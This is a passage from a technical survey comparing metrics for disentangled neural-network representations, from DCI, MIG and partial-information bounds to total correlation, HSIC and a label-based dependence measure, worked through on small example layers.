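If the regressor uses only one copy of a factor, completeness is 1 and the score does not reflect the duplication. If it splits importance between the copies, completeness is lower. Both cases occur in practice. With two copies of each of four factors, *Measuring Disentanglement* reported a completeness of 0.7 for a random forest, close to the 0.67 that an even split implies, but 1.0 for a lasso. The reduction also depends on the size of the layer. An even split between two copies lowers completeness by 0.5 in a layer of four units, but by only 0.33 in a layer of eight.

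The choice of predictor matters even more for the XOR layer. A lasso predicts shape from $h_1$ and colour from $h_2$ and gives $h_3$ no weight, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. The scores change with a random forest that considers only one randomly chosen unit at each split. To predict shape, a tree that splits on $h_1$ first needs no further splits. A tree that starts with $h_2$ or $h_3$ gains nothing from the first split, and can then finish with either of the other two units. On average, $h_1$ gets two thirds of the importance for shape, and $h_2$ and $h_3$ get a sixth each. For colour, $h_1$ and $h_2$ swap roles. Disentanglement is then about 0.23 and completeness about 0.21, so the scores now reflect the mixing. They also penalise $h_1$, because it helps predict colour when combined with $h_3$.

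Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to the disentanglement score on two grounds. First, the score is based on entropy, so many small importances can lower it substantially. If there are 11 factors and each unit has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the others, the score is only 0.60, though each unit mainly represents one factor. Second, the score can be high even when a factor is nearly missing. Suppose there are two factors and two units. One unit has an importance of 1 for the first factor, and the other has 0.09 and 0.01 for the two factors. The score is 0.957, although the layer barely represents the second factor. This objection is weaker, because informativeness is meant to reveal missing factors, but it does show that the disentanglement score is misleading on its own. *Measuring Disentanglement* also shows this, reporting that units containing pure noise scored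 above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness with a lasso.

### Profiles of information

Ridgeway and Mozer avoid the choice of predictor by measuring disentanglement with mutual information. Their modularity score, which is unrelated to graph modularity $Q$, compares each unit with an ideal one that informs about a single factor:

$$\text{modularity}_j=1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq *}I(v_i;h_j)^2}{(M-1)\,I(v_*;h_j)^2} .$$

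Here $v_*$ is the factor that unit $j$ carries the most information about, and the layer's score is the average over units. A separate explicitness score shows whether the layer represents the factors at all. For every value of every factor, a logistic regression on all the units classifies inputs by whether they have that value. The explicitness score is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over these classifiers. The area is the probability that a classifier ranks a random input with the value above a random input without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

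In the duplicate layer, both scores are 1. In the XOR layer, explicitness is 1 and $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have a modularity of 1, but the modularity of $h_3$ is zero divided by zero. With a finite sample, $h_3$ would have a tiny, accidental amount of information about both factors, and its modularity could be almost anything between 0 and 1. Units that carry an unlabelled factor cause the same problem. *Measuring Disentanglement* found that the modularity score changed when the researchers measured only some of the eight factors in a perfect layer, while the DCI scores remained stable because their weighting discounts units that predict nothing.

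*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) introduced a similar set of three scores called InfoMEC. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formulas for the first, InfoM, which measures disentanglement, and for InfoC, which measures completeness. InfoM takes the largest entry in a unit's row of normalised mutual information $N_{ij}$, here for unit $i$ and factor $j$, as a share of the whole row:

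$$\text{InfoM}=\frac{\dfrac1d\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\max_j N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}-\dfrac1M}{1-\dfrac1M} .$$

InfoC does the same for each factor's column, with $d$ and $M$ exchanged. For the duplicate layer, InfoM is 1 and InfoC is $(0.5-0.25)/0.75$, or 0.33. The third score, InfoE, measures how well deliberately simple predictors recover the factors.

The unit with 80% on one factor and 2% on each of ten others gets very different scores from different formulas. If its mutual information has the same proportions, DCI's entropy formula gives 0.60, InfoM gives 0.78 and Ridgeway and Mozer's score is 0.999. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) points out that metrics can agree on which layers are perfect but rank imperfect ones differently.

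*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* argues that InfoM and InfoC have an advantage over DCI because they compare one unit with one factor at a time, while DCI uses joint predictors that are sensitive to their settings, especially in large layers. But because they compare single units, InfoM and InfoC can't detect the XOR unit, which a joint predictor can detect.

The table lists the scores for the three example layers. Where two numbers appear, the first is for a lasso that uses as few units as possible and the second is for the random forest described above.

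| Metric | Duplicate layer | XOR layer | Rotated layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| MIG | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SAP, with $R^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 or 0.23 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 or 0.5 | 1 or 0.21 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modularity score | 1 | 1 for $h_1$ and $h_2$, undefined for $h_3$ | 0 |
| Explicitness score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

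The rotated layer has a separate direction for each factor, but it gets the lowest possible score on every measure except explicitness and informativeness. High explicitness with low disentanglement is therefore a reason to look for subspaces before concluding that a layer mixes the factors.

### A proposed replacement and its critics

Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed their own metric, 3CharM. They assign each unit to the factor with which it has the highest mutual information, and subtract the unit's second-highest mutual information from that value. For each factor, they keep only the largest difference among its units, or 0 if it has none. The score is the sum of these numbers divided by the total entropy of the factors.

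3CharM gives a high score to a layer that has one good unit per factor, whatever the other units do. Suppose a layer has one unit for shape, one for colour and a third equal to $2s+c$, which takes a different value for each of the four inputs. The third unit has 1 bit of information about each factor. MIG is 0 because each factor has two equally informative units. If importance is proportional to information, DCI disentanglement is 0.5 because the mixed unit has half of the importance. 3CharM is 1. That score would suit an engineer who only needs one unit from which to read each factor, but it would mislead someone who wants to remove colour from the layer.

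Later assessments agreed with much of the criticism of the older metrics but also found faults in the new one, which *Measuring Disentanglement* calls DCIMIG. That paper confirmed that BetaVAE and FactorVAE overrate mixed layers, but found that DCIMIG ignored duplicate units and was vulnerable to noise and to nonlinear relations between units and factors. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, likewise criticize DCIMIG for giving a perfect score to a factor that two units encode. This is partly a disagreement about the goal, since Sepliarskaia and colleagues require only that some subset of the units be disentangled and complete. Despite the counterexamples to DCI, *Measuring Disentanglement* recommends using it with a random forest as the best all-round choice, though it was the slowest metric tested and needs careful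 tuning.

### Testing a unit alone and the layer without it

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) identifies two problems with most of these metrics. One is that the same unit can count as the representative of several factors. In the paper's example, one unit in a layer predicts both shape and colour with 75% accuracy, and the other is pure noise. If the second unit learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the layer comes closer to having one unit per factor. But MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13, because the gap between the best and second-best units for shape has narrowed.

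To fix this, they assign units to all factors at once, using no unit twice, to maximise the total mutual information. An existing algorithm finds this assignment efficiently. They then score the layer in two ways.

Single-neuron classification, or SNC, tests whether the assigned unit is sufficient. It sorts the unit's activations into as many bins as the factor has values, matches bins to values, and computes the accuracy $a$. With $r$ as the accuracy expected by chance,

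$$\text{SNC}=\max\left(0,\frac{a-r}{1-r}\right).$$

Neuron knockout (NK) tests whether the assigned unit is necessary to predict its factor. It trains one small nonlinear network to predict the factor from all the units and another to predict it from all but that unit, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's.

Neuron knockout (NK) addresses the second problem, information spread over several units. In the XOR layer, $h_2$ and $h_3$ still determine the shape after $h_1$ is removed, so NK is 0, whereas a layer with one unit for each factor would lose half its accuracy. But NK is also 0 in the duplicate layer, where $h_2$ can replace $h_1$. SNC is 1 in both layers, so the two scores together cannot distinguish harmless copies from an XOR unit.

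Mahon and colleagues trained several kinds of variational autoencoder on three sets of synthetic or robot-arm images. The table gives some of their results as percentages averaged over factors. PartedVAE is a version trained with some labels.

| Model and images | SNC | Linear classifier, all units | Nonlinear network, all units | NK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, dSprites | 24.8 | 46.2 | 89.4 | 39.9 |
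| β-VAE, Shapes3D | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| β-VAE, MPI3D | 32.6 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 19.8 |
| PartedVAE, Shapes3D | 68.3 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 41.8 |

In the β-VAE trained on Shapes3D, removing the unit assigned to a factor lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Much of the information about the factor must be spread over several units, because if the other units only held copies of the assigned unit, that unit alone would have predicted the factor well. A change of axes may be enough to isolate some of this information, since the linear classifier did far better than single units, but the nonlinear network recovered still more.

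The researchers also tested whether the metrics predict performance on new combinations of properties. They left out all images with a particular shape and size, trained a model and a classifier on the rest, and tested whether the classifier could identify both properties in the left-out images. The classifiers mostly failed. For the β-VAE on Shapes3D, accuracy was 14.75% after correction for chance, compared with 99.85% when the test images were a random sample. Across all three data sets, accuracy on the left-out combinations correlated with SNC at 0.85, NK at 0.72, MIG at 0.57 and DCI disentanglement at 0.46.

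This is some evidence for SNC, but the pooled correlations partly reflect differences between data sets, because performance on two of them was rarely better than chance. On Shapes3D alone, SNC (0.85) was only slightly ahead of DCI completeness (0.82) and MIG (0.80), and NK was lower (0.71).

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition makes the difference between copies and XOR-like encodings explicit. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, use it to split what a layer knows about a factor $v$ into four parts. For a unit $h_j$ and the set $h_{-j}$ of all other units,

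$$I(v;h_1,\dots,h_d)=U_j+U_{-j}+R+C .$$

The unique information $U_j$ is available only from $h_j$, and $U_{-j}$ only from the other units. The redundant information $R$ is available from either side. The synergistic information $C$ requires both sides together. Two more equations follow from these meanings:

$$I(v;h_j)=U_j+R,\qquad I(v;h_{-j})=U_{-j}+R .$$

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, and researchers have not agreed on a fourth equation. *Intersection Information based on Common Randomness* (2013) shows how far the proposals diverge when the target consists of two independent bits. Intuitively, each bit supplies 1 bit of unique information. The paper's own definition gives this answer, but one early definition finds 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

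Tokui and Sato avoid choosing a definition. None of the four parts can be negative, so the equations limit the range of each. For example, the redundant information must satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\;I(v;h_j)+I(v;h_{-j})-I(v;h_1,\dots,h_d)\right)\le R\le \min\left(I(v;h_j),\,I(v;h_{-j})\right).$$

Their metric, UniBound, averages a lower limit on the unique information of the best unit for each factor:

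$$\text{UniBound}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{H(v_i)}\max_j\,\max\left(0,\;I(v_i;h_j)-I(v_i;h_{-j})\right).$$

UniBound resembles MIG, but compares the best unit with all the others combined instead of with the runner-up. In the XOR layer, $h_1$ has 1 bit of information about shape and so does the pair $h_2, h_3$, so UniBound is 0, while MIG is 1. The duplicate layer also scores 0. A second decomposition distinguishes the two layers. In the XOR layer, $h_2$ and $h_3$ each have no information about shape but together have 1 bit, so all of that bit is synergistic. In the duplicate layer, $h_2$ alone has the whole bit.

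In the rotated layer, each unit has half a bit of information about the shape, and together they have 1 bit. Because the definition is left open, the limits allow each unit to hold half a bit of unique information. They also allow both units to hold none, in which case half a bit is redundant and half a bit is synergistic. A UniBound of 0 therefore does not prove that a unit has no unique information.

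To check that UniBound responds to hidden copies, Tokui and Sato appended a rotated copy of all the units to clean layers. In a calculation with five Gaussian factors and little noise, strengthening the copy lowered MIG only from 1.63 to 1.47, while UniBound fell to 0. (Both can exceed 1 for continuous factors.) MIG reacts weakly because each appended unit has only part of the information about any factor, and MIG uses just one of those units. When they did the same to trained autoencoders, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics did not detect the copy.

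Ordinary trained models had similar problems. On dSprites, FactorVAE models had a higher MIG than β-VAE models but a low UniBound, and the limits showed that they stored factors redundantly across several units. β-TCVAE models separated position and size well but encoded orientation synergistically. Identifying the type of problem is more useful than a single score, because removing copies is a different task from untangling a joint code.

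### How complex a procedure the factors require

Explicitness depends on which procedures count as simple. *DCI-ES* (2022) extends DCI with a loss-capacity curve, which shows the prediction error for predictors of increasing capacity instead of just one. It also reports the size of the representation.

A layer with only $h_1$ and $h_3$ from the XOR layer shows why a curve is informative. The two units determine the colour exactly, but logistic regression cannot do better than guessing, so the explicitness score for colour is 0.5. A small nonlinear network predicts colour perfectly. In the full XOR layer, with $h_2$ included, the simplest predictor is enough, and the only drawback of the extra unit is a larger representation.

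### Scoring groups of units

Most of these formulas penalise a layer that spreads one factor over several units, even if those units carry nothing else. Julka and colleagues partly avoid this in their metric, EDI. They divide each unit's information about a factor by the information all the units together carry about it. A unit's disentanglement score is the largest of these shares minus the root mean square of the others. They then add up the scores of the units assigned to each factor, capping each total at 1.

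Suppose a factor has four equally common values and two units each hold one of its two bits. Each unit has a share of 0.5 and carries no information about other factors, so the factor's total is 1. MIG would give the factor 0. But because EDI measures units one at a time, it gives the XOR layer a perfect disentanglement score too.

An investigator who already has candidate groups can more simply treat each group's combined activations as a single variable. With the groups $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and $\{h_3,h_4\}$, the duplicate layer scores 1 on MIG, the modularity score and UniBound, because each group contains all the information about one factor and none about the other. With the bad partition, which pairs $h_1$ with $h_3$ and $h_2$ with $h_4$, all three scores are 0.

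Completeness scores alone can mislead when comparing partitions. If the XOR layer is split into $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and $\{h_3\}$, both MIG and UniBound are 1, because the first group determines both factors and the second carries no information about either one. Detecting this mixing requires a disentanglement score such as modularity, which is 0 for the first group. The split into $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2,h_3\}$ scores 0.5 on all three metrics, because the second group determines both factors.

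Prediction can also score groups of units. Mahon and colleagues describe earlier methods that reserve one set of units for each factor during training and then try to predict each factor from the other's units. These methods aim for low accuracy, but a layer that contains no information would also produce it. Neuron knockout corrects this by comparing against the accuracy from all the units. In the duplicate layer, removing the whole shape group lowers the accuracy for shape from 100% to 50% and leaves colour at 100%.

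### Choosing a metric

Papers still use the older metrics. *DECAFS* (Jain, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an image generator on dSprites with the FactorVAE metric, DCI, SAP and MIG, all from 2017 or 2018. Of these four, only DCI could detect an XOR-like unit, and only with a suitable predictor.

*Measuring Disentanglement* advises against combining the criteria into one number, and recommends reporting every factor separately, since a good average can hide a factor that the layer handles badly. The metrics also need different amounts of data, and those based on mutual information depend on how it is estimated. An investigator can choose among them by the question at hand:

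| Question | Metric | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the units reveal which factor is fixed? | BetaVAE, FactorVAE | High scores for many mixed layers |
| Does each unit inform about one factor? | DCI disentanglement, modularity score, InfoM | May ignore XOR-like units |
| Does a single unit stand out for each factor? | MIG, SAP | Same score for two copies as for ten |
| How many units share each factor? | DCI completeness, InfoC | Depends on the predictor or on layer size |
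| Can a simple procedure recover the factors? | Explicitness score, DCI informativeness, InfoE | No information about mixing |
| How complex must the procedure be? | DCI-ES loss-capacity curve | Requires many predictors |
| Is one unit sufficient for its factor? | SNC | Ignores copies elsewhere |
| Do the other units also contain the factor? | NK, UniBound | Same score for copies as for XOR-like codes |
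| Is that information copied or spread out? | Limits on redundant and synergistic information | May leave a wide range |
| Does each candidate group carry one factor? | Modularity score and MIG, with each group as one variable | Requires both scores |

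## Measuring dependence between groups without labels

The metrics in the previous section need a label for every factor, but we can use the activations alone to measure how much information the groups in a partition share.

### Total correlation and its two parts

Total correlation measures all the dependence among a set of units:

$$TC(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}H(h_i)-H(h_1,\dots,h_d).$$

For two units, total correlation equals their mutual information. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) notes that it is never negative and is zero only if all the units are independent. The name is misleading because the measure responds to any kind of dependence, not just linear correlation. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (2014) suggests that "total dependence" would describe it better.

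For a partition into groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$, total correlation splits exactly into two parts:

$$TC(h)=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{i\in G_k}H(h_i)-H(h_{G_k})\Big)}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k}H(h_{G_k})-H(h)}_{\text{between groups}} .$$

Here $h_{G_k}$ is the combination of activations in group $k$. Its entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The between-group part is the non-separability of the partition, which for two groups is the mutual information between them. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) uses this split to train variational autoencoders, with a separate penalty weight for each part.

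The table gives both parts, in bits, for the example layers.

| Layer | Partition | Within groups | Between groups | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | $\{h_1,h_2\}$, $\{h_3,h_4\}$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Duplicate | $\{h_1,h_3\}$, $\{h_2,h_4\}$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Duplicate | $\{h_1\}$, $\{h_2,h_3,h_4\}$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| XOR | Any one unit, the other two | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the entropies of the individual units in the larger group sum to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits, so 1 bit of dependence is within that group. The other bit is between the groups, because $h_2$ is a copy of $h_1$.

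The duplicate layer has a higher total correlation than the XOR layer because of its harmless copies, so total correlation alone would rank the two in the wrong order. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) makes the related argument that training for full independence between all components may be too strict when some factors are inseparable.

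The split also isolates the effect of correlated factors. When shape and colour agree nine times in ten, the extra 0.53 bits in the duplicate layer appear only in the between-group part.

### Why pairs of units are not enough

A formula in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) writes total correlation as a sum of mutual informations, some of them conditional on other units. For three units it reads

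$$TC(h)=I(h_1;h_2)+I(h_2;h_3)+I(h_1;h_3\mid h_2).$$

In the XOR layer, the first two terms are 0 and the third, which pairwise methods leave out, is 1 bit.

Adding up the mutual information of every pair can also give too high a figure. Three copies of one fair bit have a total correlation of $3-1=2$ bits, but each of the three pairs shares 1 bit, so the pairwise sum is 3. Treating each group's combined activations as one variable avoids both errors. With more than two groups, the investigator can add the groups one at a time:

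$$\text{between}=I(h_{G_2};h_{G_1})+I(h_{G_3};h_{G_1},h_{G_2})+\cdots$$

If every unit of the XOR layer is its own group, this gives $0+1=1$ bit.

### Reading the number of bits

Two groups cannot share more information than the smaller of their entropies. One shared bit between $h_1$ and the rest of the XOR layer is the maximum, because $h_1$ has only 1 bit of entropy. Between two groups with 20 bits each, one shared bit would be a weak dependence. Dividing the shared information by the smaller entropy makes the two cases comparable, giving 1 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

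A total correlation of zero does not show that a layer is useful or separates the right factors. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, point out that units containing only independent noise score zero. The investigator should therefore also check how much information the layer contains about its input.

If activations vary continuously, two units that are exact copies share infinite information, because one gives every digit of the other. Near copies also share a lot of information. Two Gaussian units share 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99 and 4.5 bits at 0.999. Rounding the activations or adding noise keeps the result finite, but it then depends on how coarse the rounding is or how strong the noise is.

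ReLU units cause a further problem. They have a lump of probability at exactly zero and a continuous spread above it, so neither the formula for discrete variables nor the usual one for continuous variables fits. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) solves this by measuring entropy relative to a combination of ordinary length and a point at zero. Another way of writing total correlation needs no such choice:

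$$TC(h)=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{p(h)}{\prod_i p(h_i)}\right].$$

It compares how probable each combination of activations really is with how probable it would be if the units were independent.

### Comparing real activations with shuffled ones

Counting combinations works for the example layers, but 30 binary units have over a billion possible combinations, far more than a typical sample of inputs can cover. Kim and Mnih instead train a classifier to estimate the ratio in the formula above. They shuffle each unit's values separately across a batch of activations, which removes the dependence between units but keeps each unit's own distribution.

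A classifier then learns to tell real combinations from shuffled ones. If $D(h)$ is its estimate of the probability that $h$ is real, and the two kinds are equally common in its training data, then

$$TC(h)\approx\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\left[\log_2\frac{D(h)}{1-D(h)}\right].$$

To measure dependence between groups, investigators shuffle whole groups, keeping each group's activations together. A method in *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Weakly Supervised Learning (WeaSuL)* (2021) applies a classifier in this way to two blocks of units and treats them as independent if the classifier can do no better than guess.

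Suppose we split the duplicate layer into $\{h_1,h_3\}$ and $\{h_2,h_4\}$. Real activations take four combinations, each with probability 1/4. After shuffling, all 16 combinations have probability 1/16. For a combination that can be real, the ideal classifier gives

$$D=\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/16}=0.8,$$

and $\log_2(0.8/0.2)$ is 2 bits, the correct answer. For the correct partition of the same layer, shuffling leaves the distribution unchanged, so $D$ is always 0.5 and the estimate is 0. When one unit of the XOR layer is split from the other two, $D$ is 2/3 for every real combination, which gives 1 bit.

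A classifier that is too simple will miss dependence. In the XOR layer, real and shuffled activations have the same averages and the same distribution for every pair of units, so logistic regression cannot do better than guessing and would give an estimate of 0. The classifier has to combine all three units. Kim and Mnih used a network with six layers of 1,000 units, and it still consistently underestimated the true total correlation of their models.

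FactorVAE adds the estimated total correlation to the loss of a variational autoencoder. The estimate was too low, but it was good enough for training, since the true total correlation still fell. On pictures of two-dimensional shapes, the best setting scored about 0.82 on the FactorVAE metric, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. The metric tends to score mixed layers too highly, so this is only modest evidence of better separation. An underestimate is more of a problem when the estimate itself is the result, because a poor classifier makes the groups in every partition look more independent than they are.

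Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy of Hidden Layers in Deep Learning*, describe two other ways to use a trained network $T$ for the comparison. The first relies on a bound that holds for any function $T$:

$$TC(h)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\text{real}}[T(h)]-\ln \mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(h)}\big].$$

The right side is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and it equals the true mutual information for the best possible $T$. Because training with this bound can be unstable, they instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a different measure of the gap between real and shuffled activations. It cannot exceed 1 bit. In the three cases above, mutual information is 0, 1 and 2 bits, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0, 0.31 and 0.55. Both measures rank the cases in the same order, but investigators should not report the Jensen–Shannon values as bits of shared information.

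### Kernel independence tests

Kernel tests don't require a trained classifier. The usual one, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), tests whether inputs that produce similar activations in one group of units also tend to produce similar activations in the other.

For each pair of inputs $x_a$ and $x_b$, the investigator computes how similar the activations of the first group are:

$$K_{ab}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_A(x_a)-h_A(x_b)\rVert^2}{2w^2}\right).$$

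The width $w$ sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. A second matrix $L$ holds the same similarities for the other group. After shifting both matrices so that every row and column averages zero, which the tildes indicate,

$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{a,b}\tilde K_{ab}\tilde L_{ab}.$$

With enough inputs, HSIC approaches zero only if the groups are independent.

HSIC is easy to calculate for the example layers if $w$ is so small that similarity is 1 for identical activations and 0 otherwise. When $h_1$ is split from the rest of the XOR layer, two random inputs match on $h_1$ half the time and on the pair $h_2,h_3$ a quarter of the time. If the groups were independent, the inputs would match on both 1/8 of the time, but they match on both 1/4 of the time because $h_2$ and $h_3$ determine $h_1$. In a large sample, HSIC is the difference between these two rates,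 1/8. For the duplicate layer, HSIC is 0 for the correct partition and 3/16 for the partition $\{h_1,h_3\}$, $\{h_2,h_4\}$.

The investigator tests whether an HSIC value differs from zero by shuffling one group's activations across inputs many times and recomputing HSIC each time. The recomputed values form the null distribution.

With a very wide $w$, HSIC behaves almost as if similarity were the product of activations. In that case, HSIC reduces to the sum of the squared covariances between the groups, which is zero for the XOR layer. HSIC is not measured in bits, so it is better for detecting dependence than for comparing its amount across layers. Like the classifier estimate, it can serve as a training penalty. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) describes a variational autoencoder that uses HSIC to keep two groups of units independent without penalising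 dependence within either group.

### Subtracting the dependence within each class

Some dependence between units may help a network do its job. If a network sorts pictures into classes, units that respond to the same class will rise and fall together. Zhang, Hou and Song (2024), in *Label-Based Disentanglement Measure among Hidden Units of Deep Learning*, therefore use the class label $Y$, though not labels for the factors. Their measure is

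$$D_L=TC(h)-TC(h\mid Y),$$

where $TC(h\mid Y)$ is the total correlation among inputs of the same class, averaged over classes. They count lower values as better.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan had already used the same difference in 2014 and showed that

$$TC(h)-TC(h\mid Y)=\sum_i I(h_i;Y)-I(h;Y).$$

The right side compares the information the units provide about $Y$ individually with the information they provide jointly. For two units, it equals the redundant information about $Y$ minus the synergistic information, as defined by partial information decomposition.

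Ver Steeg and Galstyan look for high values because they treat $Y$ as an unknown common cause. Their method, CorEx, searches for hidden variables that explain as much of the dependence as possible and assigns each observed variable to one of them. Using about ten thousand people's ratings of fifty statements in a personality survey, CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the survey was designed to measure. Independent component analysis came closest among the other methods, but it assumes that the traits are independent, and they are not. A common cause could likewise explain why correct groups in a network share information.

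For classification, the measure can give the same layer different scores depending on the label. Suppose a layer has one binary unit for shape and one for colour, and the class label is 1 when the two units differ. The units are independent, so their total correlation is 0. Within a class, either unit determines the other, so they share 1 bit of information. The score is $0-1=-1$. If the label is the shape instead, the score is 0. The table gives the scores in bits for three labels.

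| Layer | Label: shape | Label: shape and colour | Label: whether $s$ and $c$ differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per factor | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated, coin tosses | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score depends as much on the label as on the units. With shape as the label, the rotated layer gets the same score as the clean one, although both of its units mix the factors. With the third label, the duplicate layer also gets the same score as the clean one, so the score no longer distinguishes a layer with copied units. The score depends on both how separate the units are and how they combine to predict the class, so it is a poor substitute for a between-group score.

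Zhang and colleagues derive the measure from a bound on the generalisation gap, the expected difference between a network's loss on new data and on its $n$ training examples. For a bounded loss,

$$\lvert\text{gap}\rvert\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(F;W)} .$$

$F$ contains the layer's activations and the labels for all the training examples, $W$ is the set of weights after the layer, and $\sigma$ is half the range of the loss. The bound is tighter when the weights hold less information about the training data. They then rewrite the information per example as

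$$\frac{I(F;W)}{n}=D_L-\sum_i I(h_i;Y)+H(Y)+\frac{H(W)-H(Y^n,W\mid h^n)}{n},$$

where $Y^n$ and $h^n$ are the labels and activations for the whole training set. Since $D_L$ appears with a plus sign, they conclude that lowering it should generally improve generalisation.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. By Ver Steeg and Galstyan's identity, the terms before the fraction add up to $H(Y\mid h)$, the uncertainty about the label once the activations are known. The fraction contains the same quantity with a minus sign, so the two cancel and $D_L$ has no separate effect on the bound. Zhang and colleagues expect the fraction to become small with many examples, but the part that cancels does not shrink as $n$ grows. The evidence for the measure therefore has to come from experiments.

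In the 2020 version of the work, the researchers added $\lambda D_L$ to the training loss of small convolutional networks. They estimated this term with two classifiers, one for all inputs together and one within each class, and compared the method with dropout and with a penalty on total correlation alone. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar photograph collection with 100 classes.

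| Method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.8 | 74.0 | 94.9 | 37.6 |
| Dropout | 98.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 | 43.6 |
| Total correlation | 97.8 | 73.6 | 93.4 | 38.1 |
| Label-based measure | 85.1 | 76.5 | 61.0 | 44.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the label-based penalty cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 23.8 to about 8.6 percentage points, mostly because training accuracy fell by 12.7 points. Test accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was just 0.4 points higher than with dropout.

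The comparison with total correlation is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of 0.1 and their own label-based measure a weight of 0.7. When both had a weight of 0.1, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.3% for the label-based measure and 73.6% for total correlation. Their results still suggest that making all units independent is not enough to improve classification.

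In the 2024 experiments, networks trained with the penalty classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images more accurately than those without it when the images contained Gaussian noise or 20% of the training examples had random labels. Penalising total correlation alone on MNIST also lowered the dependence within classes, so the difference between total correlation and within-class dependence hardly improved. In tests with three larger pretrained networks on a 100-class set of photographs, the penalty gave the highest accuracy in nearly all cases, beating the next best method by up to 2.78 percentage points. These experiments measured classification accuracy and did not check whether units or groups corresponded to separate factors.

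### Dependence between activations and interaction in the function

All these scores describe how activations vary together on the chosen inputs. They give no information about how later layers combine the groups. Suppose one unit copies $s$, another copies $c$, and the network computes an output $f(s,c)$ from them. The two units interact if changing the shape has a different effect for red inputs than for blue ones:

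$$\Delta=f(1,1)-f(0,1)-f(1,0)+f(0,0)\neq 0 .$$

| Inputs | Information shared by the units | $\Delta$ if the output is $s+c$ | $\Delta$ if the output is 1 when $s$ and $c$ differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0 bits | 0 | −2 |
| Factors that agree nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0 | −2 |

Changing the inputs affects only the dependence between the groups, and changing the output affects only their interaction. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to edit one group because, with the second output, flipping the shape unit reverses the effect of colour even if the two units share no information.

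Wang, Paul and Fu (2026), in *Entangling power of neural networks*, show how complex such a function can be when its inputs pass through separate groups. They consider networks of the form

$$f(x,y)=g\big(\phi_A(x),\phi_B(y)\big).$$

One encoder, $\phi_A$, turns part $x$ of the input into $K$ numbers, and another, $\phi_B$, does the same for part $y$. A decoder $g$ then combines the two sets of numbers. If $x$ and $y$ are independent, the two sets are independent too, whatever the decoder does.

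The complexity of $f$ can be measured by the rank of a table of its outputs, with one row for each $x$ and one column for each $y$. The rank is the smallest number of products $u(x)v(y)$ that add up to $f$. Physicists call it the Schmidt rank and use it to describe entanglement, the correlations between parts of a quantum system. Here it describes the function that the network computes, not the distribution of its hidden activations.

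Suppose $x$ and $y$ are strings of $n$ bits and the output is 1 only if they match. The table has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is $2^n$. A network can compute this function with $K=n$. The encoders turn each bit into $+1$ or $-1$, and the decoder multiplies together one term for each position:

$$g(u,v)=\prod_{a=1}^{n}\frac{1+u_av_a}{2}.$$

Each term is 1 if the bits match and 0 if they differ. For ten-bit strings, a function that takes two independent groups of ten numbers as input therefore has rank 1,024.

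Wang and colleagues calculate the limit for decoders that are polynomials of degree at most $p$ in each set of $K$ numbers. There are $\binom{K+p}{p}$ ways to multiply together up to $p$ of the $K$ numbers, including the constant 1. Any such decoder is a sum of at most that many products, so its rank cannot exceed that number. They call this cap the entangling power and prove that some networks reach it if $x$ and $y$ each have enough possible values. With $K=10$, the entangling power is 11 for $p=1$ and 184,756 for $p=10$.

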